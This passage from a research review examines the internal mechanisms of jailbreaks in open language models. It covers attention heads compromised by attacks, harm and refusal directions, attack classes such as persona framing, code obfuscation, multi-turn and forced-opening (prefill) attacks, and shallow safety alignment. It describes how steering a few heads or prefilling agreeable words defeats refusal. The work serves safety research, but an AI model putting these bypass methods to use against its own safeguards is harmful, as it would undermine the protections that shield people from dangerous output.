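A head can also attend to the same words as before but contribute something different. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared individual heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, using pairs of prompts where the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbroken version. Roughly 10,000 attack prompts yielded 176 such pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2, from several kinds of attack.

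One study worked backwards from the refusal direction in a middle layer to estimate how much each earlier attention head adds to it. All the readings came from a single position at the end of the prompt. The study kept the heads whose readings on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half, then checked how the jailbreaks affected those heads.

| Model | Heads analysed | Responds to harm, stable under attack | Lower under attack | Higher under attack |
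|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

Yin and colleagues call the heads with lower readings *adversarially compromised* and those with higher readings *safety-aligned*. More than 60% of the compromised heads are in the first four layers, much earlier than the gate heads Frank found in other models. The safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. More than half of the heads that respond to harm barely changed, which fits the paper's main claim that jailbreaks get around a model's safety features without erasing them.

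To test whether the compromised heads matter, the team gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the output of these heads away from refusal. Shifting eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2, while shifting about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%.

A small set of early heads can therefore switch off refusal in these models. It is less certain that real jailbreaks work this way, and Yin and colleagues say that attacks may use other routes too. The intervention subtracts a component related to refusal, and removing the refusal direction was already known to stop refusals. A closer test would restore the compromised heads' normal activity during a successful jailbreak and check whether the model refuses.

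### Are the robust heads tracking harm?

Yin and colleagues also divided each head's reading into the parts that came from the harmful request and from the jailbreak text. The harmful request contributed about equally to the readings of compromised and safety-aligned heads. The jailbreak text lowered the readings of the compromised heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the safety-aligned heads by about the same amount.

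In the worked example, added text only dilutes the signal by reducing the share of attention that harm receives. Here, the text itself contributes a negative amount. But some of the contrast between the two groups of heads follows from how the team defined them, since it sorted heads by whether jailbreaks lowered or raised their readings.

The result also casts doubt on the name "safety-aligned". If the jailbreak text raises the activity of these heads and the harmful words add little, the heads may be detecting unusual or manipulative prompts, and might respond just as strongly to a harmless request with the same jailbreak text. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because its harmless requests came from an ordinary instruction dataset and had no jailbreak text. Latent Guard had the same problem.

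The number of heads in each group depends on how much overlap the researchers allow, but the two groups stay close in size whatever the cut-off. At a looser cut-off of 0.7, Llama 3 has 98 of each. The groups would probably also be close in size if jailbreak text moved heads up or down with no connection to safety. The intervention on the compromised heads is some evidence against this, because intervening on random heads didn't have the same effect.

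The heads' readings are also only relatively robust. In the middle layers, their average strength under attack was 72% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 56% in Llama 2. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced the remaining strength by another 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2. This average ignores sign, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal also counts as active.

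The study follows the refusal direction at only one position, so it shows how the signal changes across layers but not whether harm was still readable at the end of the instruction and failed to reach the start of the response. If much of the refusal signal survives in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, some information about harm has reached that position, and either the failure comes later in the network or the signal is too weak to cause a refusal.

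### A drop in the late layers of a larger model

Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reported a possible late failure in a December post on LessWrong. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and is much larger than the others in this section. Hoffend wrote 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant meant to be harmful and a harmless paraphrase of the base. With d for the cosine distance between two activation vectors, the score at each layer is:

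score = d(base, variant) − d(base, paraphrase)

For ordinary harmful requests, the score grew through almost the whole network, peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. This may mean that the model detects the attack but something in the late layers overrides the detection.

Hoffend calls this a hypothesis. The unusual structure of jailbreak prompts, such as role-play framing or fake system tags, could by itself produce a different curve. Hoffend didn't test harmless requests in jailbreak formatting, and names that test as the critical next step. Hoffend also studied only one model, took readings after a forced blank space, and made no intervention that could show cause.

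In the published example, the base prompt asks how to break into a car, and the jailbreak variant adds an instruction to the same question. The request is equally harmful in both, so the distance between them reflects the added instruction. The score also didn't collapse. It was clearly higher in the late layers than in the early ones in 286 of the 300 sets, so this must hold for at least 46 of the 60 jailbreaks.

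### Does restoring the link bring refusal back?

Researchers could test directly for transfer failure by taking a successful jailbreak, restoring only the information that normally passes from the end of the instruction to the start of the response, and checking whether the model refuses. No published study appears to have done this.

For adversarial suffixes, the blocking experiment suggests that the direct link from the instruction end to the template tokens may not be the one that matters. The suffix is part of the user's message, so the instruction end is the last token of the suffix. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, they also cut this link, and the models refused anyway. The template tokens must therefore have picked up the harm from the request itself. These attacks seem to work because the suffix interferes at the template tokens,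 either by taking attention or by adding something of its own.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) come closest to a restoration test in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They paired successful jailbreaks with the plain requests that the model refuses, and looked for the smallest change to the jailbreak's activations that would restore the refusal. Each change sets one concept at one token to its value in the plain version. The concepts come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to break activations down into more interpretable parts.

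In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight such changes in an early layer were enough on average. The useful tokens were mostly in the user's message in early layers, but by the middle layers they were more often template tokens. This would be expected if information about harm normally travels from the request into the template and a jailbreak disturbs it on the way.

One of their examples is a role-play jailbreak that asks how to get guns illegally. Two changes in layer 11 together restored the refusal. The first strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests at the template token "assistant", and the second weakened a concept associated with harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark in the prompt. The harm-related concept was therefore too weak at a template token, which is close to what transfer failure predicts, but the result doesn't establish that the concept was strong at the end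 of the instruction.

The method also searches for any changes that produce a refusal, and these may differ from the changes the jailbreak made. For most results, Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored when the first token of the response matched that of the original refusal, and they acknowledge that this is sometimes misleading.

Frank used requests written in a substitution cipher, which the models answered by decoding or puzzle-solving. He then gave a single attention head, the gate head, the activity it has when the same request is in plain text. In Phi-4-mini, this raised refusals from 0 to 58 out of 120, as counted by an automated rule. In Qwen3-8B, the rule counted no refusals, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 plain-text versions. The cipher had cut Phi-4-mini's detection signal by 88%, so little of that signal reached the gate head, and this jailbreak looks more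 like recognition failure than transfer failure.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) removed the refusal direction on 64 plain harmful prompts, which cut refusals from 94% to 6%. Restoring 3,000 connections between components to their normal values, selected from about 261,000 candidates, raised refusals to 95%. Nobody seems to have tried restoring connections in a jailbreak, where the connections of interest would be those between the end of the instruction and the template.

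A test that restores the harm signal would need good controls. Kwon studied replies that an attacker had forced to open agreeably, and found that replacing a whole activation vector with the average for harmful requests restored refusal every time. Replacing it with the average for harmless requests did the same, so the return of refusal was not evidence that the harm signal mattered. Restoring the signal should also not make the model refuse harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrapper. And the test can work only where there is a harm signal to restore, so it may not work for some disguises, such as the computer code that Chua and colleagues found to weaken the signal itself.

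## Do all successful jailbreaks leave the recognition of harm intact?

Whether a model still recognises a request as harmful during a successful jailbreak seems to depend on the kind of attack. Studies that compare attacks disagree with each other, partly because they use "harmfulness" to mean different things and so measure different things. All of them use open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

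### Evidence that recognition survives

Zhao and colleagues applied the score from their clustering experiment to three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasion, and prompt templates, which are ready-made text that can be placed around any request. They interpreted a positive score at the end of the instruction as the model's belief that the prompt is harmful, and a positive score at the start of the response as its belief that it should refuse. The jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, but some still had large harm scores.

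The evidence supports this claim only for some jailbreaks. The paper's abstract limits it to "certain jailbreak methods", but the conference slides omit that limit and state that models "internally identify those jailbroken prompts as harmful". Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because Mishra and colleagues later found that the same formula barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones when both are in the same jailbreak wrapper. A high score could therefore be a response to the wrapper rather than to the harmful request inside it.

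The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues deals with this problem better. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both inside the same role-play wrapper. Subtracting the benign average from the harmful average then cancels whatever the wrapper adds to both. Write r for this difference without the wrapper and δ for the difference with it. The share that survives is:

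retention = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Suppose r is (3, 4), so r · r is 25. If δ is (3, 3) at the request, retention there is 21/25, or 0.84. If δ is (1, 1) at the start of the response, and r is the same there, retention is 7/25, or 0.28. Chowdhury and colleagues found this pattern across three model families and four wrappers when role-play turned a refusal into some other reply. Where they could compare, the difference at the start of the response was weaker in these cases than when the same wrapper failed and the model still refused, so the wrapper's length can't be the whole explanation.

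The high retention at the request is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request, and the harmful and benign versions contain different words, so some of the difference would remain even if the model did not recognise harm. The fall at the start of the response is more informative, because the tokens there are identical.

They also split the wrappers into persona, scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others, so "role-play" is probably not one mechanism. Reversing selected changes that role-play had made at the start of the response restored refusals, but this doesn't show where the signal had weakened.

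### Evidence that jailbreaks lower perceived harm

By contrast, Ball and colleagues found that, in most of the seven chat models they examined, the harm reading at the end of the instruction was clearly lower with a successful jailbreak than without one. They tried 26 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests.

The size of the drop didn't predict how well an attack worked. Jailbreaks that involve poems lowered the reading more than almost any other kind, but they succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, and 30% on Qwen1.5 14B. One persona prompt lowered Qwen's reading much less and succeeded 96% of the time.

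To test whether the drop matters, the researchers built a *jailbreak vector* for each kind of attack by averaging the change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a plain request. Subtracting the vector for one kind of jailbreak usually stopped the other kinds too. They then removed the part of each vector that lay along the harmfulness direction and repeated the subtraction. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still worked.

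| Model | Subtracting a random vector | Subtracting a jailbreak vector | The same, without its harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

Removing the harm component made the vectors much less effective in the first three models, but made almost no difference in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness is a central mechanism shared by different jailbreaks, though not the only one.

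But the component may not represent harmfulness, since Ball and colleagues measured it at a template token. They checked their direction by adding it to harmless questions and showing that the model refused them, but adding the refusal direction would have the same effect. If the component instead promotes refusal, the table shows only that jailbreaks reduce refusal, which nobody disputes.

### A smaller signal and a reversed one

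The choice of token explains some of the disagreement, but it's hard to say how much. When Ball and colleagues computed the direction from an average over all the tokens of the request, the drops became smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but they didn't disappear. The readings still came from around the end of the instruction, so the new direction didn't fully remove the problem of position.

The direction that Ball and colleagues used is better than most in one respect, because differences in vocabulary and punctuation should affect it less. They had a language model rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words and sentence structure.

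Both findings could be true of the same prompt, because the two teams also asked different questions. Ball and colleagues asked how far the reading falls, and Zhao and colleagues asked which group of requests it ends up closer to. In the earlier worked example, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score from the harmful average of 6.4 to 4.4 reduces perceived harm but leaves the request closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one.

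Such a drop could still cause the jailbreak if refusal needs a higher score. "Recognition survives" could therefore mean that the signal stays on the harmful side, or that it stays strong enough to cause a refusal. The transfer-failure explanation requires the second. To settle this, researchers would have to take both measurements on the same prompts and models, and include harmless requests in the same wrappers.

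A second study, *JailbreakScope* by He, Wang and colleagues, supports Ball and colleagues but has a similar weakness. It trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones in five models and applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks moved the activations towards the safe side. But when the researchers translated the probes' directions into vocabulary, they got words of agreement and refusal, such as "Sure" and "Sorry". These directions may therefore reflect how the model plans to begin its reply more than how it views the request.

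### The attacks that succeed look less harmful

Averages over a whole class of attack can hide which individual prompts succeed. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues presented a model with 100 harmful and 100 benign goals, each both plainly and in a jailbreak wrapper. They trained a harm score on attention patterns and compared it with what the model wrote.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the wrappers raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. The chance that the score ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one fell from 94% to 80%, so the score still mostly distinguished wrapped harmful requests from wrapped benign ones. Latent Guard had done badly on this test.

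However, the 27 successful attacks were concentrated among the harmful prompts with the lowest harm scores. A randomly chosen success scored above a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A high average harm score across all 100 attacks therefore doesn't show that the score stays high in the 27 that work.

The wrapper doesn't seem to create this pattern. The pattern was even stronger among the plain harmful requests, where a successful request scored higher than a failed one only 13% of the time, though there were only five successes. The amount by which the wrapper lowered a request's score also predicted success much less well than the score itself. The model may represent some requests as mild even without the wrapper, so that only a small change is needed to make it comply.

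Luo and colleagues measured attention from the last position of the prompt, so their score may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If it does, low scores among successful attacks are unsurprising, since the model did not refuse them. They found the same reversal with a score based directly on refusal words. Their result is good evidence against treating all attacks in a class alike, but weaker evidence that the model failed to recognise the successful ones as harmful.

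### Harm and refusal measured together

Chua and colleagues kept the two positions separate, measuring harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens. They then plotted each successful attack with harm on one axis and refusal on the other. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. They tested persona framing, code obfuscation and *semantic rewriting*, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target model answers it. They left out adversarial suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them.

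The three attacks occupied different regions in Llama 3.1 8B. This is the best evidence that jailbreaks don't all fail at the same stage, but Qwen2.5 7B showed a different pattern:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Harm high, refusal suppressed | Both moderate to high |
| Semantic rewriting | Harm negative, refusal active | Both moderate to high |
| Code obfuscation | Both close to harmless requests | Both close to harmless requests |

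Only code obfuscation gave the same result in both Llama and Qwen. Chua and colleagues describe Qwen's results as a replication with differences between attacks, but those differences affect the main point. Persona framing looks like transfer failure only in Llama. Qwen seems to have both a harm signal and some refusal signal under persona framing, but it still complies.

The paper's two descriptions of rewriting in Qwen are also inconsistent. The harm reading for rewriting is moderate to high in the plot of one late layer, but negative for both models in the discussion of all layers. I would give the Qwen result for rewriting little weight until someone repeats it.

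Llama's negative harm reading for rewritten requests is also odd, because it was strongest in the first and last few layers. In the first layers, the vector at the end of the instruction holds little information beyond the token at that position, so the early part of the reading may only reflect how rewritten requests end. The late part might be a real failure to recognise harm, but the measurement can't distinguish that from an effect of how the requests end.

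Chua and colleagues also measured harm and refusal signals in the first 32 tokens of the replies, using new directions computed from reply text. Both signals were strong in both models for persona framing and rewriting, and moderate for code obfuscation. So a model may still register harm in its reply even if it showed no sign of recognising harm in the request.

That doesn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful all along, because by then its input includes its own harmful text. Chua and colleagues also used the highest reading across tokens for each attack, which biases the results upward.

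### Why does rewriting succeed with the refusal signal active?

In Llama, semantic rewriting gets the model to answer even though the refusal direction stays active. This conflicts with one of the paper's summaries, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The abstract's more careful version is that attacks suppress either the harm signal or the refusal signal. That fits the Llama result, but not the Qwen plot in which both readings stay high.

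The simplest explanation is that the refusal signal is present but too weak, particularly if the prompt also pushes the model to comply.

The signal may also reflect something other than a decision to refuse. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-related text. Such text might score highly on the refusal direction because of its subject. They didn't rewrite harmless requests in the same style, which would test this.

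Alternatively, the refusal signal may be real, but later computation overrides it. The plot for Llama comes from layer 27 of 32, so a few later layers could still change the outcome. Kompella and Mahajan found late attention that works against refusal in Sarvam-30B, though nobody has looked for it in this case. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) similarly proposes that successful attacks leave safety features active but route the computation around them. Its evidence includes individual pairs of prompts, so this is a hypothesis about rewriting rather than an explanation of it.

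An experiment could distinguish these accounts. If the signal is too weak, a small increase along the refusal direction should restore refusal. If the signal reflects the subject of the text, harmless rewrites of the request should also produce it. If later layers override the signal, undoing their contribution should restore refusal without changing the signal.

### A competing signal

A model might also receive the harm signal in full and comply because the jailbreak adds something that outweighs it. *JBShield* (2025) argues this using two directions. The *toxic concept* separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is associated with words such as "caution" and "warning". The *jailbreak concept* separates jailbreak prompts from the plain harmful requests inside them. The study found that models still recognise the toxic concept in jailbreak prompts, and it attributes their compliance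 to the jailbreak concept.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes the method as extracting both concepts from activations at the last token, which in a chat format is normally where the response starts. If harm is still readable there, the information has already passed through the template, so a failure to transfer it between positions doesn't explain why the model complies. This needn't contradict the low refusal scores that Zhao and colleagues found at the same position. Mishra and colleagues showed that readings there track the model's decision only in later layers, so a study's result could depend on which layer it examines.

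Finding a direction in a model's activations that represents a jailbreak concept is little evidence that the direction causes compliance. Any wrapper changes the activations, so subtracting the activations for plain prompts from those for wrapped prompts always gives some direction, even when the wrapper fails.

The vectors that Ball and colleagues built are similar to the jailbreak concept but provide better evidence. Adding them made models answer previously refused requests far more often than adding random vectors did. Subtracting them stopped more attacks than subtracting a random vector, even after the researchers removed the harm component. In Qwen1.5 14B, 30% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 61% with the random vector. Something besides a loss of perceived harm therefore seems to help these jailbreaks produce compliance. Ball and colleagues caution that removing one direction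 may not remove everything related to harm, so remaining harm-related information could explain part of the effect.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, no single message has to look very harmful. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used three automated attack methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how well the models' activations separated harmful conversations from benign ones over successive turns.

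The separation generally improved towards the end of the conversation. It was best when the model had the whole history and usually worse when it had only the latest message, so the separation depends partly on earlier messages. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

The improvement may have a more ordinary cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Attackers who escalate gradually ask for harmful things more openly at the end, so the later messages are easier to classify. Attacks may also differ in style from ordinary conversations. The direction that worked best came from the final turns of these conversations, and directions from single requests were less reliable. If refusal depends on the direction that the model uses for single requests, a detector could find harm in a conversation even when the model's refusal mechanism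 mostly misses it.

The evidence about refusal is weaker still. Husieva and Alvarez had no direct measure of refusal, so they used the difference in activations between successful and failed attacks at the token that closes the user's turn. This direction was only weakly aligned with the harm directions. They made no interventions, so the result can't show that losing a refusal signal caused the attacks to succeed.

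An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a Llama model's representation of its own final reply moved towards the benign region as the conversation got longer. The study used five handmade attacks on one model and measured the reply instead of the request. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could represent the conversation as harmful and its own answer as acceptable.

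### The attacks compared

The table combines these measurements with the earlier results on suffixes, persuasion and ciphers. "Recognition" means a reading of harm before the reply begins. The last column rates the evidence for the whole row.

| Attack class | Recognition of harm | Refusal signal before the reply | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | Intact on the harmful words when the suffix follows them; unsettled at the end of the instruction | Suppressed | Good for the loss of refusal, including interventions; weak for recognition |
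| Persuasion | Partly survives; the usual harmfulness direction reads it poorly | Low overall | Moderate for recognition across fifteen models; weak for the cause of compliance |
| Persona framing and role-play | Mostly survives | Weakened in most tests; moderate to high in one Qwen model | Moderate; matched harmless requests and interventions for role-play |
| Semantic rewriting | Negative in Llama; inconsistent in Qwen | Active | Weak; one study without harmless rewrites |
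| Code obfuscation and ciphers | Low | Low | Moderate; similar results in a few small models |
| Multi-turn attacks | Easier to read in later turns | No direct measurement | Weak; correlations only |

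## What if the failure comes after the reply has begun?

A model can be about to refuse at the start of its reply and still comply because of the words that come next. The simplest way to cause this is a *forced opening*, also called a prefill. Whoever runs the model writes the first few words of its reply, usually an agreeable phrase, and the model continues from there.

Forced openings are a useful test case because, under causal attention, the forced words can't change any vector in the user's message or the template, which come before them. The vector at the response start is identical to the one from which the model would have produced its refusal, so failed transfer to that position can't explain why the model complies. This makes forced openings a clear case of override, and we know that from the architecture without any measurement. A later transfer could still fail, though, because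 the positions inside the reply also have to get information about harm from the prompt.

Forcing a model to open its reply with chosen words can still make it answer harmful requests. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, got harmful answers this way from all 50 open-weight models they tested, and larger models were generally no safer. But generic agreeable openings, which most of the experiments below use, succeeded only about 20% of the time on six large recent models.

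### From 100% refusal to 3%

Kwon designed the head-removal experiments described earlier as part of a study of forced openings. The main results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with some checks on larger models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | The same, with a forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
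| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

Most of these replies really were harmful. In a sample of 50 from the smallest Qwen model, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and Kwon judged 45 of those to be real compliance.

A probe at the last prompt token gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that this model answered. The same requests scored about the same when the model refused them without the forced opening, and harmless requests scored 0.055. Kwon points out that the attack could not have lowered the score, because the forced opening comes after the token where the probe reads. The probe also generalised poorly, averaging 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like its training data but only 0.49 on harmful requests from another collection.

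A weaker, noncommittal opening was more informative because it produced both outcomes. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. When a refused request was compared with an answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, against 50% by chance. Prompt length and the number of alarming words did not predict which requests the model refused. The harm signal therefore seems to affect the outcome when the opening is weak, but a strong opening seems to outweigh it. With 70 requests, this is moderate evidence.

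### Adding harm back to the reply

Kwon then added the harm direction to the activations during the reply to see where it would restore refusal. The intervention covered 22 positions, from the forced opening through the next 18 tokens. The first half of this window contains the opening and about seven generated tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
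| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window, at half strength | 0% |

Adding the direction to the first half of the window is enough to restore refusal, and adding it to the second half makes little difference. The first half includes an opening that the model didn't write, so calling it the "first half of the response" is slightly misleading. In a follow-up, adding the direction only to generated tokens restored refusal at most 3% of the time, compared with 57% when the opening was included. The intervention works mainly by changing how the model represents the opening it has to continue.

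The length of the opening matters too. Adding the harm direction restored refusal 86% of the time after a very short opening but only 6% to 12% of the time after a long one that promised detailed steps.

The harm direction has an effect of its own, but a fair share of the refusals it restored came from disturbing the model mid-sentence. In the best layer, the harm direction restored refusal 48% of the time, while 24 random directions of the same size averaged 14%. The random directions varied a lot, and one reached 60%. The gap held up on new requests, at 42% against 13%.

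### Results that shrank under controls

The study includes an unusually open account of effects that didn't hold up. One was the effect of the whole-vector replacement described earlier, which was equally strong with vectors from harmless requests.

At the first step of the reply, the reading along the harm direction tracked which words stood at that position, so its drop after the forced opening does not show that the refusal was suppressed. The reading was 2.80 when the model was about to refuse and 0.22 after the forced opening. It fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon forced the reply to begin with an innocent phrase introducing a fun fact.

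Kwon also withdrew a claim about whether harm and refusal are separate. The harm and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 in deep layers, which at first looked like evidence that refusal depends on something other than harm. But many of the refusals behind that figure were mistaken refusals of harmless requests that contained alarming words. When Kwon varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately, harm affected refusal much more than vocabulary did. The Qwen model refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests written to sound alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless ones.

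### Transplanting a refusal

A single direction restored fewer than half of the refusals, so Kwon tried a richer intervention. With the average taken over many requests and over the early part of the reply, the vector is:

d = average activation while refusing − average activation under the forced opening

Kwon computed the vector d from 260 harmful requests and added it to the early reply on 100 other harmful requests. Refusal rose from about zero to 74%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0% refusal. The same procedure in Phi-3-mini gave 69% refusal, compared with 2%.

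Transplanting this vector raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The vector comes from activations recorded while the model was writing a refusal, so it could simply make apologetic words more likely, but then refusals of harmless requests should have risen more. Its effect seems to depend on the prompt containing a harmful request, which suggests that information about harm is still available to the model after the forced opening.

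### Ordinary text continuation

A few agreeable words at the start of a reply could lead the model to comply for either of two reasons. They might disable something that safety training built, or the model might only be continuing the text in the way it began, as every language model does.

Kwon tested this by cutting the attention that early generated tokens pay to the forced opening. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Cutting the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had no such effect, and cutting later tokens' attention to the opening did almost nothing.

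The key comparison used a *base model*, which has had no post-training and so no trained refusal to disable. If the opening worked by disabling a safety mechanism, the cut should make no difference in the base model.

| Model | Harmful content with the forced opening | After cutting attention to the opening | After an equal cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
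| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depend on the opening in much the same way, so Kwon concludes that the opening affects the rest of the reply mostly through ordinary text continuation. I find this convincing as far as it goes, because any model that can't attend to the phrase it is continuing should fail to continue it coherently, with or without safety training.

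Safety training may still contribute something. When the cut made the compliant continuation less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusing words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon can't tell whether this is a suppressed refusal coming back or only the model's default when it has nothing else to continue. Most of the compliance also remained after the cut, partly because the cut can't affect the first generated token, which the model predicts from the last forced word's vector.

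The full set of experiments covers only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting attention to the opening removed harmful content but didn't bring back refusals. Kwon is an independent researcher and the sole author, so a replication by a second team would be very useful, though the code and the record of every control are public. Generic openings work poorly on the large models that Struppek and colleagues tested, so the near-total collapse in the small ones is probably not typical.

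### Safety training that covers the first few words

The behaviour was known before Kwon's work. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and called this *shallow safety alignment*. They compared the token-by-token predictions of Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with those of their base versions on harmful replies. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

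The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose a base model gives the first token of a harmful reply a probability of 0.5, and the rest a probability of 0.8 once that token is in place, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.4. Training can make harmful replies very rare by lowering only the first number, say to 0.001, which reduces the probability of the whole reply to 0.0008. But if someone supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.8.

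Qi and colleagues forced base models to begin their replies with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time on its own and 2.1% of the time after an apologetic opening. For Gemma, the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%. Since the base models could already continue a refusal, safety training only had to make them start with one.

Forcing the Llama 2 chat model to begin its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful replies 42% of the time, and forcing forty tokens raised this to 57%. Further training on examples that begin harmfully and then refuse cut these rates to between 3% and 5%. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from a gap in the training data, since people rarely write demonstrations that start to explain a crime and then refuse.

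Their account explains where training has its effect, but not why the effect stops there when the training examples contain whole refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). In standard training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and each later word 0.9, the push is 0.98 on the first word and 0.1 on each later one, so most of the learning happens at the start.

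Their proof assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the reply. In the two Llama base models they measured, p rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, so the real effect should be milder than the proof implies.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the vulnerability isn't limited to the start of the reply. A short harmful passage inserted into the middle of a refusal can turn the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. Kwon found that only the early part of the reply matters, but always placed the forced words at the beginning, and the "late" positions were at most 18 tokens after them. The two results are compatible if the critical stretch is wherever the harmful text begins.

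Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the attention heads involved. They put the same agreeable phrase either inside the user's message or at the start of the reply. In Llama 2 7B, moving it to the reply raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to between 16% and 58%, depending on the set of requests. On the set with the highest rate, disabling three "safety heads" raised the rate from 58% to 75%, and disabling three "continuation heads" lowered it to 44%. Disabling three random heads did not change the rate.

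A few attention heads may matter when the opening of the reply is forced, because that opening brings the model closer to the point where it switches between refusing and complying. Single heads didn't matter in Kwon's test on plain requests.

Deng and colleagues also gave both of their models a version of the reply inversion task. With its safety heads disabled, Llama 2 called only 52% of harmful requests harmful, down from 89%. Disabling Qwen2.5 7B's safety heads made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut the figure from 97% to 45%, possibly because a push towards refusal turned "Yes" into "No". They conclude that the heads recognise harm in Llama and carry out refusal in Qwen. The conclusion about Llama is better supported, because the fivefold amplification might simply have damaged Qwen.

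### Harm is still readable in the middle of a reply

If a model keeps complying because it is continuing the text already in its reply, interrupting that text should help it refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, did this by inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when its reply was forced to begin with 100 tokens of harmful text. With the template tokens inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

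In the open models that Zhang and colleagues studied, a probe on the inserted template tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe did consistently worse on the last ordinary token of the reply. They conclude that the template tokens gather evidence of harm that is otherwise hard to read.

By that point the model can also see its harmful reply, so the result is weak evidence of what it recognised in the original request. The inserted tokens put the model at a position where it has learned to refuse, and they also start a new turn, so it has no unfinished sentence to complete. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but both are consistent with the model having the information and continuing anyway.

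### A request the model understood too late

The best-documented case in a commercial model is a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic (2025) examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, began to explain, and then refused in its second sentence.

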